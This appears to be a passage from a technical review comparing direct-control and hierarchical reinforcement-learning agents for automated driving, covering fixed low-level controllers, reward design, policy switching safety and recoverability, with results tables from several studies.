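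They also tried both agents, with the convolutional network, on a two-way road where the truck had to overtake a slower vehicle despite oncoming traffic. Neither agent had a collision. The speed-and-lane agent was again faster, with an index of 1.11 compared with 1.06 for the other agent, where the reference was a truck that stayed behind the slow vehicle.

### A truck between two lanes

An agent trained without the penalty for lane changes drove the truck between two lanes, so the penalty is more than a minor comfort term.

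The truck can end up between lanes because a lane change takes 2 to 3 seconds and the agent chooses again after one. If it asks for the left lane and then the right, the steering model turns back before the truck reaches the left lane. The steering model follows each target correctly, so the fault lies in the sequence of targets. Without the penalty, the reward had no term against straddling a line, and a truck between two lanes may even have had an advantage if it could move into whichever lane cleared first.

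With the penalty, making a request every second subtracts 1 per second, which cancels the reward for driving at full speed. A designer could get the same result by making the agent wait for each lane change to finish. The truck of Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani works this way, although its reward also kept the lane-change penalty. A fixed lane-keeping policy therefore keeps a vehicle in its lane only if the designer also limits how often the agent may change the target, either in the reward or in the rules for switching.

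### Handing the speed to the IDM

Pathare and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2024 and revised it in 2025. Their truck drives 2,200 metres along a highway in SUMO among 15 cars travelling at 15 to 35 m/s. The direct agent chooses once a second whether to keep its speed, raise it by 1 m/s or cut it by 1 or 4 m/s, and whether to stay in its lane or move left or right. The other agent has the eight actions described earlier, which set a time gap, adjust the desired speed or start a lane change, and the IDM computes the acceleration.

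Both agents trained on the same basic reward. At each step they receive their speed as a share of the maximum, with the same deductions as the 2018 trucks. On arrival they also receive 100 divided by the travel time in seconds. For a two-minute trip that bonus is 0.83, less than the reward for one second at full speed.

The agent placed above the IDM earned more reward with all three learning algorithms that Pathare and colleagues tried. They used PPO for the detailed tests, five rounds of 100 episodes each.

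| | Direct control | Agent above the IDM |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 70.6% | 97.8% |
| Collided or left the road | 29.4% | 1.6% |
| Mean speed | 19.43 m/s | 18.56 m/s |

The direct agent crashed or left the road about once every 5.7 km, and the other agent about once every 136 km. The second agent's eight failures in 500 episodes are consistent with a true failure rate of roughly 0.7% to 3%, so the improvement is too large to be due to chance. The second agent also drives more slowly, which adds about five seconds to a complete trip.

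It is harder to tell what caused the improvement, because the two designs differ in more than who sets the speed:

- The IDM recalculates the acceleration every 0.1 seconds, while the direct agent can respond to a braking car only once a second.
- The direct agent can slow down by at most 4 m/s in one decision. The IDM's formula can demand harder braking in an emergency.
- The direct agent can change speed and lane in the same decision. The other agent has to choose one or the other, although the IDM goes on using the latest speed and time gap.
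- The agent above the IDM makes no decisions during its 4-second lane changes.

Pathare and colleagues didn't test a direct agent with ten decisions a second and stronger brakes. That would be a fairer comparison, though the agent would also have ten times as many decisions to learn from in each trip.

The direct agent was also a weak learner. All the algorithms ran with the default settings of a standard software library. In an earlier test, Pathare and colleagues added the distance to the vehicle ahead as a separate input, and the direct agent's failure rate fell from 39% to 29.4%. The state already contained that distance among the data on the surrounding vehicles, so the agent had been failing to use information it had. Changing the network removed all the collisions in the 2018 experiment, so direct control could probably achieve a failure rate well below 29.4% here.

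### A reward in euros

The IDM made the truck safer, but the reward was still hard to write. Pathare and colleagues next replaced the basic reward with the truck's operating costs. The driver costs €50 an hour and electricity €0.50 per kilowatt-hour. A collision, a near collision or leaving the road costs €1,000, and each lane change subtracts 0.1. Arrival earns €2.78, the cost of an ideal trip at 22 m/s plus a 20% profit, so an ideal trip nets about €0.46.

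With this reward, the truck crawled along at 2.39 m/s and usually ran out of time.

| Reward | Arrived | Crashed or left the road | Ran out of time | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual costs and income | 3.6% | 3% | 93.4% | 2.39 m/s |
| Arrival income × 10 | 1% | 2.2% | 96.8% | 1.56 m/s |
| Arrival income × 36 | 98.8% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 18.24 m/s |

Crawling wastes money, since the driver's wages for a trip that runs out of time come to almost €7. But the agent has to look far ahead to learn this. The wage per second is the same at any speed, so driving faster saves wages only by ending the trip sooner. Driving slowly saves electricity immediately, while the income comes only on arrival, after a discount factor of 0.99 per second has shrunk it considerably.

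Driving properly is still a better policy than standing still. A crash-free trip at 22 m/s has a discounted return of about −€0.40, compared with about −€1.40 for a truck that stands still until time runs out. But the penalties are €1,000, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of incurring one early in the trip cancels this one-euro advantage, and an agent in training runs much greater risks than that.

Even at a crawl, the truck failed in 3% of its trips, at an average cost of €30 per trip. Adding wages, electricity and income from its occasional arrivals gives a total of about −€37. The truck trained with the inflated arrival income would get about −€9 under the original reward. Both totals leave out near collisions and lane changes. The faster truck was therefore better under the original reward, but PPO didn't find that policy until Pathare and colleagues multiplied the arrival income by 36.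 The truck's operating costs on the road were then €3.58 per trip, compared with €3.85 when SUMO's own rules drove it.

They also tried removing both the multiplier and the lane-change penalty, and dividing the wage and electricity costs of each step by the distance covered in it. One second of wages then counts 11 times as much at 2 m/s as at 22 m/s, so slow driving is penalized immediately. Averaged over five trained models, the share of trips that reached the target rose from 2.5% to 73.25%, and the mean speed rose from 2.14 to 14.42 m/s. Collisions and departures from the road fell from 6.2% to 3.5%.

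Dividing by distance puts the terms on a common scale, but the agent then no longer minimises the truck's operating costs. At a steady speed v, the driver's wages for a whole trip are proportional to 1/v before the division and to 1/v² after it. The agent with the divided terms still did considerably worse than the agent with the multiplied income.

Introducing the costs in stages made little difference. In the first stage, the agent learned from the penalties and wages alone and drove at 11.38 m/s. Adding electricity in the second stage reduced its speed to 3.80 m/s. With the division by distance, speed fell only from 12.27 to 10.38 m/s, but the final success rate of 73.5% was almost the same as without stages.

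In their 2026 paper, Pathare and colleagues describe this kind of manual tuning as tedious and difficult for engineers. They now keep safety, time and energy as three separate rewards and train one policy that takes their weights as an input. An operator can change how the truck drives by changing the weights after training, without retraining the policy. Someone still has to choose the weights, but can compare the results first.

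### A learned speed at a crossing

Rahmani, Körpe and colleagues (2026) controlled more of the conditions in *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control*. They trained two PPO agents to cross an intersection without traffic lights, using the same reward and 4 million training steps for each. One agent controls the car directly. The other picks a reference speed ten times a second, and a model predictive controller (MPC) plans the acceleration and steering for the next 1.6 seconds. Because the agent and the controller act equally often, a slower decision rate can't explain the difference between the two agents.

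The MPC follows a given path and limits acceleration and steering, but it has no hard constraint against collisions. A separate rule covers these by projecting every other vehicle forward at its current speed and direction. If the projection shows a collision too soon, the rule replaces the agent's reference speed with a steady deceleration to zero. The rule is also active during training, so the agent learns with the same safety system it will have afterwards.

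Rahmani and colleagues also tested the MPC alone, with a nominal speed of 10 m/s. They ran each method for 1,000 episodes at each traffic density. In the table, the first figure is the share of episodes in which the car arrived, and the second is the share in which it collided.

| Traffic | Learned speed with MPC | MPC alone | Direct control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 94.8% / 5.2% | 89.4% / 10.5% | 83.4% / 5.9% |
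| Moderate | 82.6% / 17.2% | 77.6% / 22.3% | 73.8% / 26.1% |
| Hard | 67.3% / 32.2% | 62.8% / 36.4% | 53.3% / 42.1% |
| All | 81.6% / 18.2% | 76.6% / 23.1% | 70.2% / 24.7% |

All the collision rates are high because Rahmani and colleagues deliberately made the test hard. The other vehicles do not avoid collisions, and some crashes are difficult or impossible to prevent.

In easy traffic, the direct agent collided about as often as the agent above the MPC, but it left the road or ran out of time in another 10.7% of episodes. The MPC therefore helped there mostly by keeping the car on its path. In denser traffic, the agent above the MPC also had fewer collisions.

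The MPC alone had nearly as many collisions as the direct agent, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. So the fixed controller by itself does not explain the combined system's lower collision rate. The learned speeds helped as well, presumably because the agent could slow down or speed up before the emergency rule was needed.

The significance tests compare episodes, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if Rahmani and colleagues trained the agents again. The researchers acknowledge that the direct agent might improve with more training or more work on the reward, but they deliberately held it to the same conditions.

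Rahmani and colleagues then tested all three methods on a highway on-ramp without retraining. The direct agent drove off the road within the first few steps in every one of its 3,000 episodes, while the two methods with an MPC completed every episode in easy and moderate traffic. The comparison is uneven because the MPC receives a reference path for the new road. The agent's observations, as the paper lists them, contain positions, speeds, headings and progress along the path, but not the shape of the road. An agent that learned to steer through one intersection from such data has little information about how to steer on a different road.

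In the hardest merging traffic, adding the learned agent above the MPC raised the collision rate from 12.2% of episodes to 16.7%. The steering policy worked on the new road, but the agent's speed choices did not transfer as well. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that these choices, which suited the intersection, interfered with the MPC's timing at the ramp.

### When direct control crashes less

Two studies from 2025 found the opposite for collisions. In *Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) compared several designs on a simulated three-lane highway. One was a PPO agent that steers and accelerates directly. Another picks a behaviour once a second and uses a PID controller, a feedback controller that corrects deviations from a target, to carry it out.

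| | Direct control | Agent above a PID controller |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 0.01% | 0.33% |
| Mean speed | 8.87 m/s | 10.43 m/s |
| Lane changes per episode | 1.11 | 6.22 |
| Mean distance from lane centre | 0.22 m | 0.09 m |

The collision rates can't be shares of the 100 test episodes, since a single collision would be 1%. They may be rates per time step. If a step is one second, the direct agent's 0.01% could be a single collision, so the 33-fold difference between the designs is very uncertain.

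The direct agent had fewer collisions partly because it attempted much less. It changed lanes about once per episode and mostly followed slower traffic, and Jin and colleagues call it over-conservative. The two agents also use different learning algorithms, so the fixed controller is not the only difference between them.

The type of controller probably matters too. Like the proportional controllers described earlier, a PID controller does not brake for the vehicle ahead, so there is little reason to expect the agent above it to have fewer collisions. The agent did keep the car closer to the middle of its lane, which is a task the PID controller performs.

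Jin and colleagues' own system learns at both levels and has a safety module that corrects risky actions. It had a collision rate of 0.03% at a mean speed of 12.61 m/s, so it was both safer and faster than the agent that used a fixed low-level controller. Even without the safety module, its collision rate was 0.07%. A system can therefore combine speed with few collisions without a fixed low-level policy, although the safety module here relies on the IDM and a standard steering rule for its fallback actions.

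*Extensive Exploration in Complex Traffic Scenarios using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yurtsever and Redmill, 2025) compares a direct agent with a hierarchical system. The ego vehicle starts in the left lane with one slow vehicle ahead and another in the lane to its right. To get past them, it has to slow down and then change lanes twice. The direct agent chooses among nine combinations of steering and acceleration, while the hierarchical system has a high-level agent that sets a target lane and speed.

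Zhang and colleagues trained the high-level agent on top of a rule-based planner. They then froze the agent and trained a second network to replace the planner. The finished system therefore contains no fixed driving policy, although its high-level agent learned with one.

In 300 tests, the direct agent had no accidents but never got past the slow vehicles. The two-level system got past them in 97.67% of the tests and had an accident in the other 2.33%. Its mean speed was 13.42 m/s, compared with 10.29 m/s for the direct agent.

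The discount factor may explain much of this difference. It was only 0.8 per step, and the reward for speed is about 0.13 at 10 m/s and 1 at the target speed of 15 m/s. Ignoring the small terms for steering and lane position, staying behind the slow vehicles forever is worth

0.13 / (1 − 0.8) ≈ 0.67.

If overtaking takes nine steps and the car then drives at 15 m/s for good, those later rewards are worth

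0.8⁹ × 1 / (1 − 0.8) ≈ 0.67.

Overtaking is therefore barely worthwhile for the direct agent, apart from the rewards it collects along the way, and even a small risk of the 10-point accident penalty could make it not worth attempting. The high-level agent keeps each goal until the planner reaches it, so if the program discounts once per goal, the same manoeuvre is discounted fewer times and is worth much more. Zhang and colleagues tried more random exploration for the direct agent, and it still didn't learn to overtake. Raising the discount factor would have been a better test.

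The direct agent's results also cast some doubt on the main argument for fixed policies. Its reward had terms for speed, lane position, steering and accidents but none for following distance, yet the agent learned to follow the slow vehicle without hitting it. The task was easy, since that vehicle kept a constant speed and each test lasted only 25 steps, but an accident penalty can be enough to teach this behaviour, at least in simple traffic.

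### What the division contributes

The division most clearly helps weak learners. In the 2018 experiment, the safety advantage disappeared when the network improved, and Pathare and colleagues' direct agent had trouble using even the distance to the vehicle ahead. Drivers not trained by trial and error can also benefit. In *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used language models to drive the surrounding vehicles in a simulator. The vehicles had far fewer collisions when the model picked a manoeuvre for a route planner to carry out than when it output the controls or a series of waypoints.

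Safety early in training depends on whether the agent can easily find a safe choice. The lane-only truck could avoid collisions by never changing lanes, because the IDM kept its distance from the vehicle ahead. H-CtRL had no comparably safe choice that also made good progress, and choosing its controllers at random led to many collisions. A fixed policy can therefore make early training safer, but an untrained agent may still be unsafe.

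The effect on speed varied between studies. Direct control was about 9% faster in the 2018 experiment and 5% faster in Pathare and colleagues' tests, but slower in both studies from 2025, where the direct agents hardly overtook. A high-level agent can find an overtaking manoeuvre more easily because one choice covers many steps. Once a direct agent has learned to overtake, its finer control can be an advantage.

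The choice of targets matters even when the division stays the same. In *Learning High-Level Decision Making with an Interaction-Aware Attention-Based Network in Autonomous Driving* (2026), an agent with finer steps in its action set learned more steadily on a highway and ended with a higher reward than one with the original set. The paper attributes this to smaller changes in the low-level controller's targets, which made collisions less likely. Some of the differences between direct and divided control may also come from the choice of action set.

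Designers can also put the same safety rule under both kinds of agent. *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* does this with a braking criterion that requires

gap + (front car's speed² − rear car's speed²) / (2b)

to stay above a minimum distance, where b is the maximum braking rate of both cars. When the front car is faster, the gap itself has to be large enough. For the agent with continuous actions, the program clips the desired speed and position to values that satisfy the criterion. For the agent with options, it blocks unsafe manoeuvres and breaks off any that become unsafe. The most flexible agent with options, which can choose speed and lane manoeuvres separately, performed best in varying traffic. Since both designs had the same safety rule, this advantage can't come simply from adding one. It also means that a designer who wants a guaranteed distance can leave the speed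 to a learned agent and limit what it may ask for.

Like the 2018 experiment, the later ones don't test whether a fixed policy allows a simpler reward, because both agents get the same reward. Nearly all of these rewards penalise short distances or risky positions as well as crashes. Rahmani and colleagues, for example, subtract up to 2 points per step for being close to another vehicle, even for the agent above the MPC. To test this, someone would have to train both kinds of agent with and without the distance term. If the direct agent got much worse without it and the agent above the fixed policy did not, that would be good evidence that the policy had replaced that term.

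## How safety fails when the low-level policies seem safe

A low-level policy keeps the car safe only from certain states, and only while its assumptions about the brakes, the sensors and the other drivers hold. The high-level agent can select the policy too late, interrupt it halfway or set a target outside its range. All nine of H-CtRL's regulators had safety constraints, for example, but the car still crashed in 8% to 10% of its test episodes.

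### Switching too late

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary queue at 9 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². It needs 9² / (2 × 4) ≈ 10 metres to stop. If the agent selects a stopping policy 15 metres from the queue, the car stops with 5 metres to spare. If the agent selects the same policy 5 metres from the queue, the car hits it at about 6.4 m/s. By then no other policy would prevent the collision, because the queue is only about half a second away and a lane change takes several seconds.

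An agent that chooses once a second has to act even earlier, no later than about 19 metres from the queue. If it keeps a fast policy at 18 metres, the car will be 9 metres away at the next decision, which is already too close.

Policies can also differ in the states they can handle. A gentler policy that never brakes harder than 2 m/s² needs about 20 metres to stop from 9 m/s, so 15 metres is enough for the stopping policy but not for the gentler one. Switching to a new policy is safe only if the current state is in that policy's safe set, the set of states from which it can avoid a collision.

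Designers can avoid this problem by making every policy preserve the same safe set. For the queue, let h be the gap minus the stopping distance, so h = s − v²/8. The set of states with h ≥ 0 is *forward invariant* if a car that starts in it never leaves it. Xu, Grizzle and colleagues (2016), in *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control*, turn this requirement into a limit on each command:

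dh/dt ≥ −γh.

The smaller the remaining margin h, the more slowly it may shrink. With γ = 1 per second, a car at 9 m/s may hold its speed if h is 9 metres. It must brake at 2 m/s² or more if h is 4.5 metres, and at the full 4 m/s² if h is zero. If every policy stays within this limit, the agent can switch between them at any time and in any order, because each policy starts with the car inside the set and keeps it there.

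Xu and colleagues enforce such limits with a small optimisation program that changes the ordinary controller's command as little as possible. The program works even if the controller is a black box, so a designer could use the same one as a filter under every low-level policy.

Policies that run at the same time can also make each other unsafe. The car's speed affects how it responds to steering, and its sideways motion affects its speed. Xu and colleagues therefore write a contract between the lane-keeping and cruise controllers. Lane keeping is safe if the speed stays within a given range, and cruise control keeps it there as long as the sideways motion stays within limits that lane keeping guarantees. If an agent sets a desired speed above that range, it breaks the contract, and the car may leave its lane even though both controllers work as designed.

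*Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* uses its braking criterion as a shared limit of this kind. Before a lane change, the program checks the criterion along the car's path to the target lane, with the other vehicles' positions held fixed. Those vehicles keep moving during the 5 seconds of a real lane change, so the program repeats the check at every time step. An emergency option, which is always available, slows the car as fast as the safety limits allow and, if the state is already unsafe, steers towards the nearest safe one. None of the trained policies crashed, even during training, but the surrounding vehicles all followed fixed, deterministic rules.

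Other designs cover the case where no choice is safe. Jin and colleagues' safety module normally replaces a risky choice with the highest-valued one below a risk limit. If every choice exceeds the limit, it picks the least risky. Jin and colleagues give risk less weight early in training to keep the agent from settling on an overcautious policy, so the check is weakest when the agent is least experienced.

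### Switching too often

Frequent switching between policies can cause problems even if each policy works well alone. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, study switching among controllers that are each stable, meaning that each one alone brings any error back to zero. Switching among them can still make the error grow without limit.

Each controller has its own measure of the error, which shrinks at some rate r while that controller runs. At a switch, the new controller's measure may be larger than the old one's by a factor of up to μ. If every controller runs for at least τ seconds, the error dies out when

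μ × e^(−rτ) < 1, or τ > ln μ / r.

With μ = 4 and r = 1 per second, the minimum time between switches, or *dwell time*, is about 1.4 seconds. Hespanha and Morse prove that the intervals only need to be long enough on average. For a large enough τ, it is sufficient to limit switches to N₀ + t/τ in any period of t seconds. With N₀ = 2 and τ = 5 seconds, this permits up to 14 switches in a minute, a few of them in quick succession. The proof covers linear systems and nonlinear systems that meet some further conditions.

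A stable system can still be unsafe, because the error may become too large before it shrinks. Switching between incompatible targets also makes the error too large, and according to *Switching Among Feedback-Linearizing Output Sets (Melds)* (2025), a longer dwell time between switches cannot prevent this. For example, if two lane-keeping policies aim for lines a metre apart and the car has only half a metre of room, waiting longer between switches won't keep it in its lane.

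Making a car wait before it can switch policies can be dangerous. A car that must stay with a fast policy for 1.4 seconds at 9 m/s travels 12.6 metres, which is more than its stopping distance. Hespanha and Morse warn that in nonlinear systems a fixed wait, called a dwell time, can let the state run out of control before the next switch. They analyse an alternative called hysteresis, in which the system switches only when another controller's score is better by a set proportion.

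The safe set must also account for any minimum time before the system can switch policies. *Invariance in Constrained Switching* (2017) describes a method that treats N policies with a minimum time of τ steps as N × τ separate modes. H-CtRL's nine regulators each run for ten steps, so this method would give 90 modes to check.

A more practical solution is to delay only some switches. In the Simplex architecture, a car normally uses a high-performance controller and switches to a simpler, more dependable one when it reaches the edge of a safe region. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) makes this switch immediate and uses the dwell time only to decide when the car may switch back.

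### Cancelling a lane change

Rezaee and colleagues object to fixed durations because any deadline for a lane change can be wrong. If it is too short, the agent may learn to cut across sharply to finish in time, and if it is too long, the agent may drive too conservatively. Their behaviour planner can choose again at every step, so it can cancel a lane change that has already begun.

The motion planner below the behaviour planner is a trained network that chooses a speed and one of several parallel corridors in each lane. It earns reward only in the middle corridor. To start a lane change, the program shifts the corridor labels so that the car appears to be one corridor off-centre. The motion planner moves the car into the corridor now labelled as the middle, and the program keeps shifting the labels until the car reaches the new lane. If the behaviour planner cancels the lane change, the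 program moves the labels back to the original lane and the car returns to that lane's centre. The motion planner can also stay in its current corridor if another vehicle occupies the next one.

At each step, the motion planner receives 1 if the car is in the middle corridor and either drives close to the target speed or follows another vehicle at about the safe distance

d = vτ + d₀,

where τ is the desired time gap and d₀ the distance when stopped. Following earns the reward only if all corridors are blocked. In every other case the reward is 0, although Rezaee and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for strong acceleration.

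The behaviour planner receives a reward of 1 for each step above a speed threshold, −5 for each lane change to the left and 0 otherwise. Ignoring discounting, a move to the left must therefore lead to at least five additional steps above the threshold to offset the penalty. The threshold is higher in lanes further left, which encourages the car to keep right.

Rezaee and colleagues first trained the motion planner for a million steps while a simple program kept requesting lane changes. They then trained the behaviour planner for 400,000 steps on top of the finished motion planner, so that it could learn what the motion planner did well and badly. For comparison, they wrote rule-based versions of both planners. The table gives averages per 1,000 steps from a 40,000-step test in SUMO.

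| Behaviour planner / motion planner | Reward | Collisions | Lane changes | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned / learned | 699 | 2.1 | 25 | 43.2 km/h |
| Rules / rules | 627 | 3.5 | 73 | 44.2 km/h |
| Rules / learned | 531 | 3.4 | 79 | 41.3 km/h |
| SUMO's own driver | 511 | 1.6 | 88 | 41.8 km/h |

The rule-based behaviour planner earned less reward and drove more slowly with the learned motion planner than with the rule-based one, but its collision rate barely changed. If half of its lane changes were to the left, the extra lane changes account for only about 16 of the 96 points it lost, so it must also have spent less time above the speed threshold. A low-level policy can be good on its own but a poor match for the planner above it. Replacing one therefore means retesting the whole system and probably retraining the agent.

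The two learned planners had 85 collisions in the whole test, compared with 141 for the two rule-based ones. SUMO's driver had 65, but the difference between 65 and 85 could be due to chance. The learned pair's higher reward seems to come entirely from changing lanes less often. Rezaee and colleagues did not test a learned behaviour planner above the rule-based motion planner, which would have shown how much of the improvement depends on training the two planners in sequence.

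They also showed a cancelled lane change in Webots, the more realistic simulator. At 50 km/h, a complete change would have taken about 8 seconds. The behaviour planner withdrew its command partway through, and the car moved back until the command returned.

Turning back can be as dangerous as going on, because another car may have moved up behind the space that the ego vehicle left. The motion planner has learned to avoid such collisions, but no hard constraint prevents them. The controller in *Rule-Based Safety-Critical Control Design using Control Barrier Functions* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) also bases the stage of a lane change on the traffic, but it applies a constraint like the one on h whenever it calculates a command, so the same limits hold whether the car is changing lanes or returning.

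### Situations missing from the tests

*Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making* trains an agent on dangerous situations that are rare in ordinary traffic. In these situations, which follow the UN rules for automated lane keeping, the car ahead brakes, another car cuts in and then brakes, or the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a third car braking hard. The agent receives a reward for reaching its goal and a penalty otherwise. A safety check called a shield blocks any action that it predicts would cause a collision or take the car off the road, and the low-level pilot carries out the actions that pass.

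The study's filter excludes scenarios that require a lane change in under 6.5 seconds, which can hide avoidable crashes. At 30 m/s, the car covers 195 metres in that time. Suppose the car ahead swerves away and reveals a stationary vehicle 65 metres in front. Braking at 6 m/s², the car would need 75 metres to stop. If its tyres can provide a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s² in each direction, it could move 3.2 metres sideways in about 1.8 seconds, while travelling 54 metres forward. A quick swerve would avoid the crash, but the fixed pilot cannot make one, and the filter removes the scenario that would show this.

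Filtering out scenarios in which every available choice fails makes sense for training, since an agent can't learn to solve them. In testing, it makes the system look safer than it is. If the filter removed one scenario in five and the car would have failed them all, a measured success rate of 95% would correspond to only 76% over the full set. A fairer test would count the excluded scenarios as failures, and the designer could then add a faster evasive policy.

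The results are mixed even with the filter. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the car reached its goal.

| Driver | Recorded traffic | Car ahead brakes | Cut-in | Hidden braking car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane and speed | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random choices | 64% | 53% | 46% | 24.5% |
| Trained on recorded traffic | 88% | 52% | 61.5% | 16% |
| Trained on recorded and dangerous scenarios | 82% | 94.5% | 69.5% | 75% |

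An agent trained only on recorded highway traffic solved no more of the braking scenarios than random choices did, and fewer of those with a hidden car. Adding dangerous scenarios to training helped a lot, but the agent still failed about 30% of the cut-ins and a quarter of the hidden-car scenarios. Some of these failures may be time-outs or stops rather than collisions. The shield can only block bad actions, which doesn't help if the remaining actions are also bad.

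The study also removed the pilot and let the agent control steering and acceleration directly. In a single simple braking scenario, the agent with the pilot was reaching its goal more than 95% of the time after 200,000 steps. The direct agent never reached the goal in a million steps and ended up leaving the road almost every time. But the part of the shield that guards against leaving the road doesn't work without the pilot. Removing the pilot also removed that protection, so the comparison can't show how much the pilot alone contributed.

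### Planners with faulty assumptions

Hand-written planners also suffer from logic bugs and forgotten corner cases, although they work well in the situations their developers had in mind, according to *Single-step Options for Adversary Driving* (Sakib, Yao and colleagues, 2019). The paper's simplest planner, for example, moves right if the gaps in the right lane are large enough, without checking how fast the vehicles there are moving. A 20-metre gap to a car behind closes in 1.3 seconds if that car is 15 m/s faster.

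Sakib and colleagues tested three planners that assume other vehicles stay in their lanes. The ego vehicle had to cross from the leftmost to the rightmost of four lanes. Seven of the vehicles around it changed lanes at random, regardless of the traffic around them, with a 1% chance in every 16-millisecond step, or once every 1.6 seconds on average. They also trained two DQN agents. One chose between accelerating, braking, holding its speed and moving right. The other could also choose the action that the simplest planner suggested.

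| Driver | Collided | Reached the right lane |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that checks gaps | 14.2% | 69.4% |
| Planner that checks gaps and speeds | 11.6% | 69.6% |
| Planner that maps collision risk | 9.9% | 71.7% |
| Agent in direct control | 6.0% | 70.1% |
| Agent that can also use the gap planner | 2.1% | 85.0% |

The planner that maps risk had no collisions in a simpler test where the other vehicles kept to their lanes. It crashed in about one episode in ten when vehicles left their lanes. Traffic in the second test was much wilder than on any real road, so the crash rates are a poor guide to ordinary driving, but they show that a safety guarantee can depend entirely on one assumption.

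The agent with access to the planner learned when to ignore it. It performed best by a wide margin, although 12.9% of its episodes ended in some other failure, such as running out of time or coming within 2 metres of another vehicle. But an agent that can overrule the planner has direct control again and needs to learn safety from its reward, so Sakib and colleagues subtracted 10 for a collision and 1 for coming too close.

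Sensor errors can have the same effect as a wrong assumption. If a car at 9 m/s measures 12 metres to the queue, it appears to have almost 2 metres to spare, but if the true distance is 9 metres, it can no longer stop before reaching the queue. The tests of IAHRL showed that errors in predicted paths matter too. A designer can subtract the largest likely error from every gap before checking it, but the car will then drive more slowly and change lanes less often.

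### Making other drivers brake

An agent can avoid collisions by relying on other drivers to brake. Neither of the rewards that Rezaee and colleagues use includes a term for the braking that the ego vehicle forces on the car behind. The behaviour planner loses 5 points for moving left, whether the lane is empty or a faster driver has to brake hard. The motion planner receives the gap to the car behind as an input, but its only incentive to use that information is to avoid a collision, which would end the episode.

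This can become a safety problem outside the simulator. Suppose the ego vehicle pulls out at 20 m/s, 15 metres ahead of a car doing 30 m/s. If the other driver reacts at once, braking at 10² / (2 × 15) ≈ 3.3 m/s² is enough. If the driver takes a second to react, only 5 metres remain and the car must brake at 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage. Vehicles that follow the IDM react at once, so an agent trained among them may learn that such a gap is safe.

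Replayed traffic has the opposite fault, because a recorded car behind the ego vehicle never brakes for it. The other cars in the scenario-based study also never brake for it, since they follow preset paths. An agent trained this way could become too cautious about vehicles behind it, and tests would overstate the danger of some manoeuvres.

MOBIL's limit on the new follower's braking is a partial remedy, but it must allow for reaction time. In this example, a limit of 4 m/s² requires a gap of 12.5 metres if the follower reacts instantly and 22.5 metres if it reacts after one second. The limit still permits many lane changes that annoy other drivers or start a traffic jam. A penalty in the reward for the followers' braking, much like MOBIL's politeness factor, could discourage these lane changes.

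### Whether the car can still recover

In the queue example, no policy can keep the car safe at 5 metres, but at 15 metres its safety depends on the policy. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, draw this distinction for any existing driving policy. The policy's *feasible set* contains the states from which it will stay safe indefinitely. Its *recoverable set* contains the states from which it would eventually fail, but some other sequence of actions could bring the car safely back to the feasible set.

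At 9 m/s, the feasible set for the gentle policy, which brakes at 2 m/s², begins about 20 metres from the queue. Starting from 15 metres, the policy would crash. But if the car first brakes at 4 m/s² for 5.25 metres, it slows to 6.2 m/s with 9.75 metres left, and the gentle policy can complete the stop from there. A car travelling at 9 m/s is therefore recoverable between about 10 and 20 metres from the queue, but any closer and it can't avoid a crash.

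To find the feasible set, Guan and Li start with all currently safe states and repeatedly remove those from which the policy leads to an unsafe or already removed state. They give every other state a recovery score of βᵀ, where β is slightly below 1 and T is the smallest number of steps needed to return to the feasible set. The score is 0 if no safe return exists. A second network learns to maximise this score by correcting the output of the original policy, which stays frozen.

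On the road, the car would have to estimate both quantities. Corrections start when the estimated feasibility falls below 0.3 and the recovery score is at least 0.1, and they stop when feasibility rises above 0.9. The gap between the two feasibility thresholds (hysteresis) keeps the system from switching back and forth.

Guan and Li tested the method on 1,708 nuPlan scenarios. The original policy collided or left the drivable area in 244 of them. The corrections repaired 117 of these failures but caused 13 new ones, so the total fell 43%, to 140. Conventional reinforcement learning, which retrained the whole policy on the same unsafe scenarios, repaired 111 failures and caused 593 new ones. It is therefore a large advantage to leave the original policy alone where it already works. In the scenarios it had handled safely, the corrections were active only 1.2% of the time.

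The safety proof assumes that both sets are known exactly, and it covers only disturbances that leave the car in one of them. The networks learn from simulated drives of limited length, so they may have misjudged recoverable states in some of the 127 remaining failures. In others, the car may have been beyond recovery from the start.

One of the repaired cases also shows why the definition of safety matters. The ego vehicle was approaching a red light when a car from the side moved into its path. The original policy slowed down and collided. The corrected one sped up in three short bursts and got past with 53 centimetres to spare. The other car's movement was a recording, so it could not react, whereas a real driver might have stopped. The recovery training counted only collisions and leaving the drivable area as failures, so it did not discourage accelerating towards a red light.

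## What is given up and where the hand-written specification goes

An agent that chooses among fixed policies can never make the car do something that none of them would do, however long it trains. The reward is shorter, but engineers still have to make most of the decisions it used to contain. They make them when they configure the low-level policies and choose which ones to include.

### The best policy in a smaller set

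Let O be the set of options the agent may choose from. Sutton and colleagues define the best value it can reach from state s as

V*_O(s) = max V^μ(s), over all policies μ that choose only from O,

where V^μ(s) is the expected return from following μ. An agent that controls the car directly at every time step could copy any of these policies and could also do other things, so its best value V*(s) is at least as high. Training can bring the first agent up to V*_O but no further. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves upper limits on the loss for several classes of options.

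In practice, an agent in direct control may fall far short of the optimal value V*. Fixing the low-level policy helps a weak learner because it removes bad policies, such as accelerating into the car ahead, as well as good ones. Losing the good ones matters more for a strong learner, such as the better of the 2018 truck agents, which drove about 9% faster when it controlled its own speed.

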